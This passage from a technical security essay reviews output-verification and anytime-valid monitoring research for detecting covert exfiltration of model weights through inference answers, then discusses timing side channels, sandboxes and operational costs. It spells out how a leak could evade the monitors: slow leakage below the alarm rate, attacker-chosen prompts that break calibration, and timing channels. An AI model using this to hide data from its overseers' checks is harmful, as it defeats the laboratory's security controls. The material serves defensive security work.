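A bandwidth limit can't be lower than the volume of legitimate traffic, but a developer can reduce the share of that traffic that an attacker can use. Rinberg and colleagues do this by replaying answers on a trusted server.

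A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the server then picks one at random using a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token, and nearly always does. In experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out differently, because GPUs add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding errors.

In the proposed system, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server replays a random sample and scores how plausible each token is, given the seed. If the check would accept *k* different tokens at one position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. For a whole answer,

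hidden bits ≤ log₂ *k*₁ + log₂ *k*₂ + … + log₂ *k*<sub>*n*</sub>

where *n* is the number of tokens. This ceiling applies to accepted answers whatever method the attacker uses.

Rinberg and colleagues tested open models of up to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel, so the theft that took one day in their example would take more than 200 days. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate is per token, over 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at 1%, compared with about 5% at 0.01%.

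Subverted code could still leak a key, because a key is so small. For simplicity, the researchers assume that two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, which allows about 0.02 bits per token. Sending the 8 trillion bits of weights would then take 400 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit key would take only 12,800, or about 26 answers of 500 tokens. The researchers also calculate how much traffic to sample to include at least 1,000 malicious answers. This makes sense for detecting bulk theft, but an attacker stealing a key would never send that many.

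Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch with the replay. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and *λ* is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers. Honest traffic should not make the score grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, where the alarm sounds. The monitor in fact averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity. Allowing for errors in measuring the honest rate, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs.

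They simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting. The table shows six attacks. The last column is the product of the hidden bits per token, the average length of an honest answer and the median number of answers before the alarm, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Model | Attacker knows the seed | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught | Median answers before alarm | Bits out by then |
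|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.10 | 100% | 6 | 130 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | No | 0.16 | 100% | 10 | 500 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.18 | 100% | 9 | 740 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 0.12 | 100% | 14 | 470 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.026 | 100% | 85 | 980 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 0.030 | 0% | No alarm | 2,100 after all 250 |

The monitor never raised an alarm on honest traffic, and it caught every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed. However, in all but one of these rows, the attacker would have sent more than 256 bits before being caught. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that leaks too slow for their monitor to detect could still carry small secrets. The weights are much safer, because at 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a million tokens a second would need more than eight years to leak them.

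The same experiment raises doubts about the 2025 method. When the alarm was set to go off at the first token that method classed as dangerous, 98% to 100% of honest streams triggered it, and none of the attacks without the seed did. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left the alarm rule to the user, so this result applies to one rather harsh rule. The new monitor's guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay like those it was calibrated on. An attacker who can choose the prompts might be able to break that condition.

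Anthropic's roadmap says the company has a prototype that runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also signs all of its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not said how many hidden bits per token could pass the prototype's check.

A laboratory that builds a verification server needs to keep it independent of the engine. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server's code is honest, but a subverted toolchain could put the same implant into both. Building the server with a separate toolchain would help, as would letting it report only a pass or a failure. The server also has to read the answers, so if customers want end-to-end encryption, it has to run in an enclave too. The small trusted component should encrypt the answers after the check, because nobody can test encrypted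 bytes for hidden data.

### Sandboxes and fixed timing

Both papers leave out side channels, but a team can still limit how much information leaks through the timing of answers. If an observer can distinguish *n* delivery times for an answer, the timing carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Sixteen distinguishable times give 4 bits per answer, so 64 answers could carry a 256-bit key. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule reduces *n* to one, as long as the engine cannot affect the schedule.

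Ryoan, a research system from 2016, applies this idea to untrusted programs in Intel SGX enclaves. It runs each program in a sandbox, controls its input and output, and clears its memory between requests. The size and timing of the output depend only on the size of the input, not its content. Erebor, from 2025, sandboxes programs in confidential virtual machines, which are closer to how AI laboratories serve models. It uses a small monitor that also restrains the guest operating system.

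Neither system solves the problem for model weights. Both protect a customer's data from the program that processes it and return the result to the same customer. An inference engine has to keep the weights between requests, and one of its many customers may be working with the attacker, so the content of its answers still needs a separate check.

### Costs to serving, debugging and research

Keeping the key in a separate component should slow the service very little, because that component is used mostly when a server starts. Checking answers adds more overhead. The verifier reads a finished answer in one pass, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing it token by token. Replaying every answer would therefore add roughly 20% to 33% to the computation needed to write it, and replaying a tenth of them would add 2% to 3%. If the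 service holds each answer until the check is finished, customers also can't read it as it is written. A fixed release schedule has the same drawback, and padding every answer to one length wastes bandwidth.

Some ways of speeding up inference become harder to use. Rinberg and colleagues tested ordinary decoding but not speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to confirm. Changing the serving software may also require recalibrating the monitor.

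Limiting output makes debugging harder because engineers normally copy logs and memory dumps to their own machines. A dump from an inference server could contain a large part of the weights. Engineers would have to examine dumps inside the facility, and the enclave would send out only short error codes from a fixed set. Some faults will take much longer to fix as a result.

Research is probably the hardest case, because researchers routinely move saved models and large volumes of internal data. Teams that need more bandwidth will ask for exceptions, and an insider can use an approved exception to move weights. Anthropic's 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its unfinished tasks. A laboratory can give each exception an expiry date, a maximum volume and a second approver. It can also keep researchers' environments separate from the production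 enclaves, so that an exception for one doesn't raise the limit for the other.
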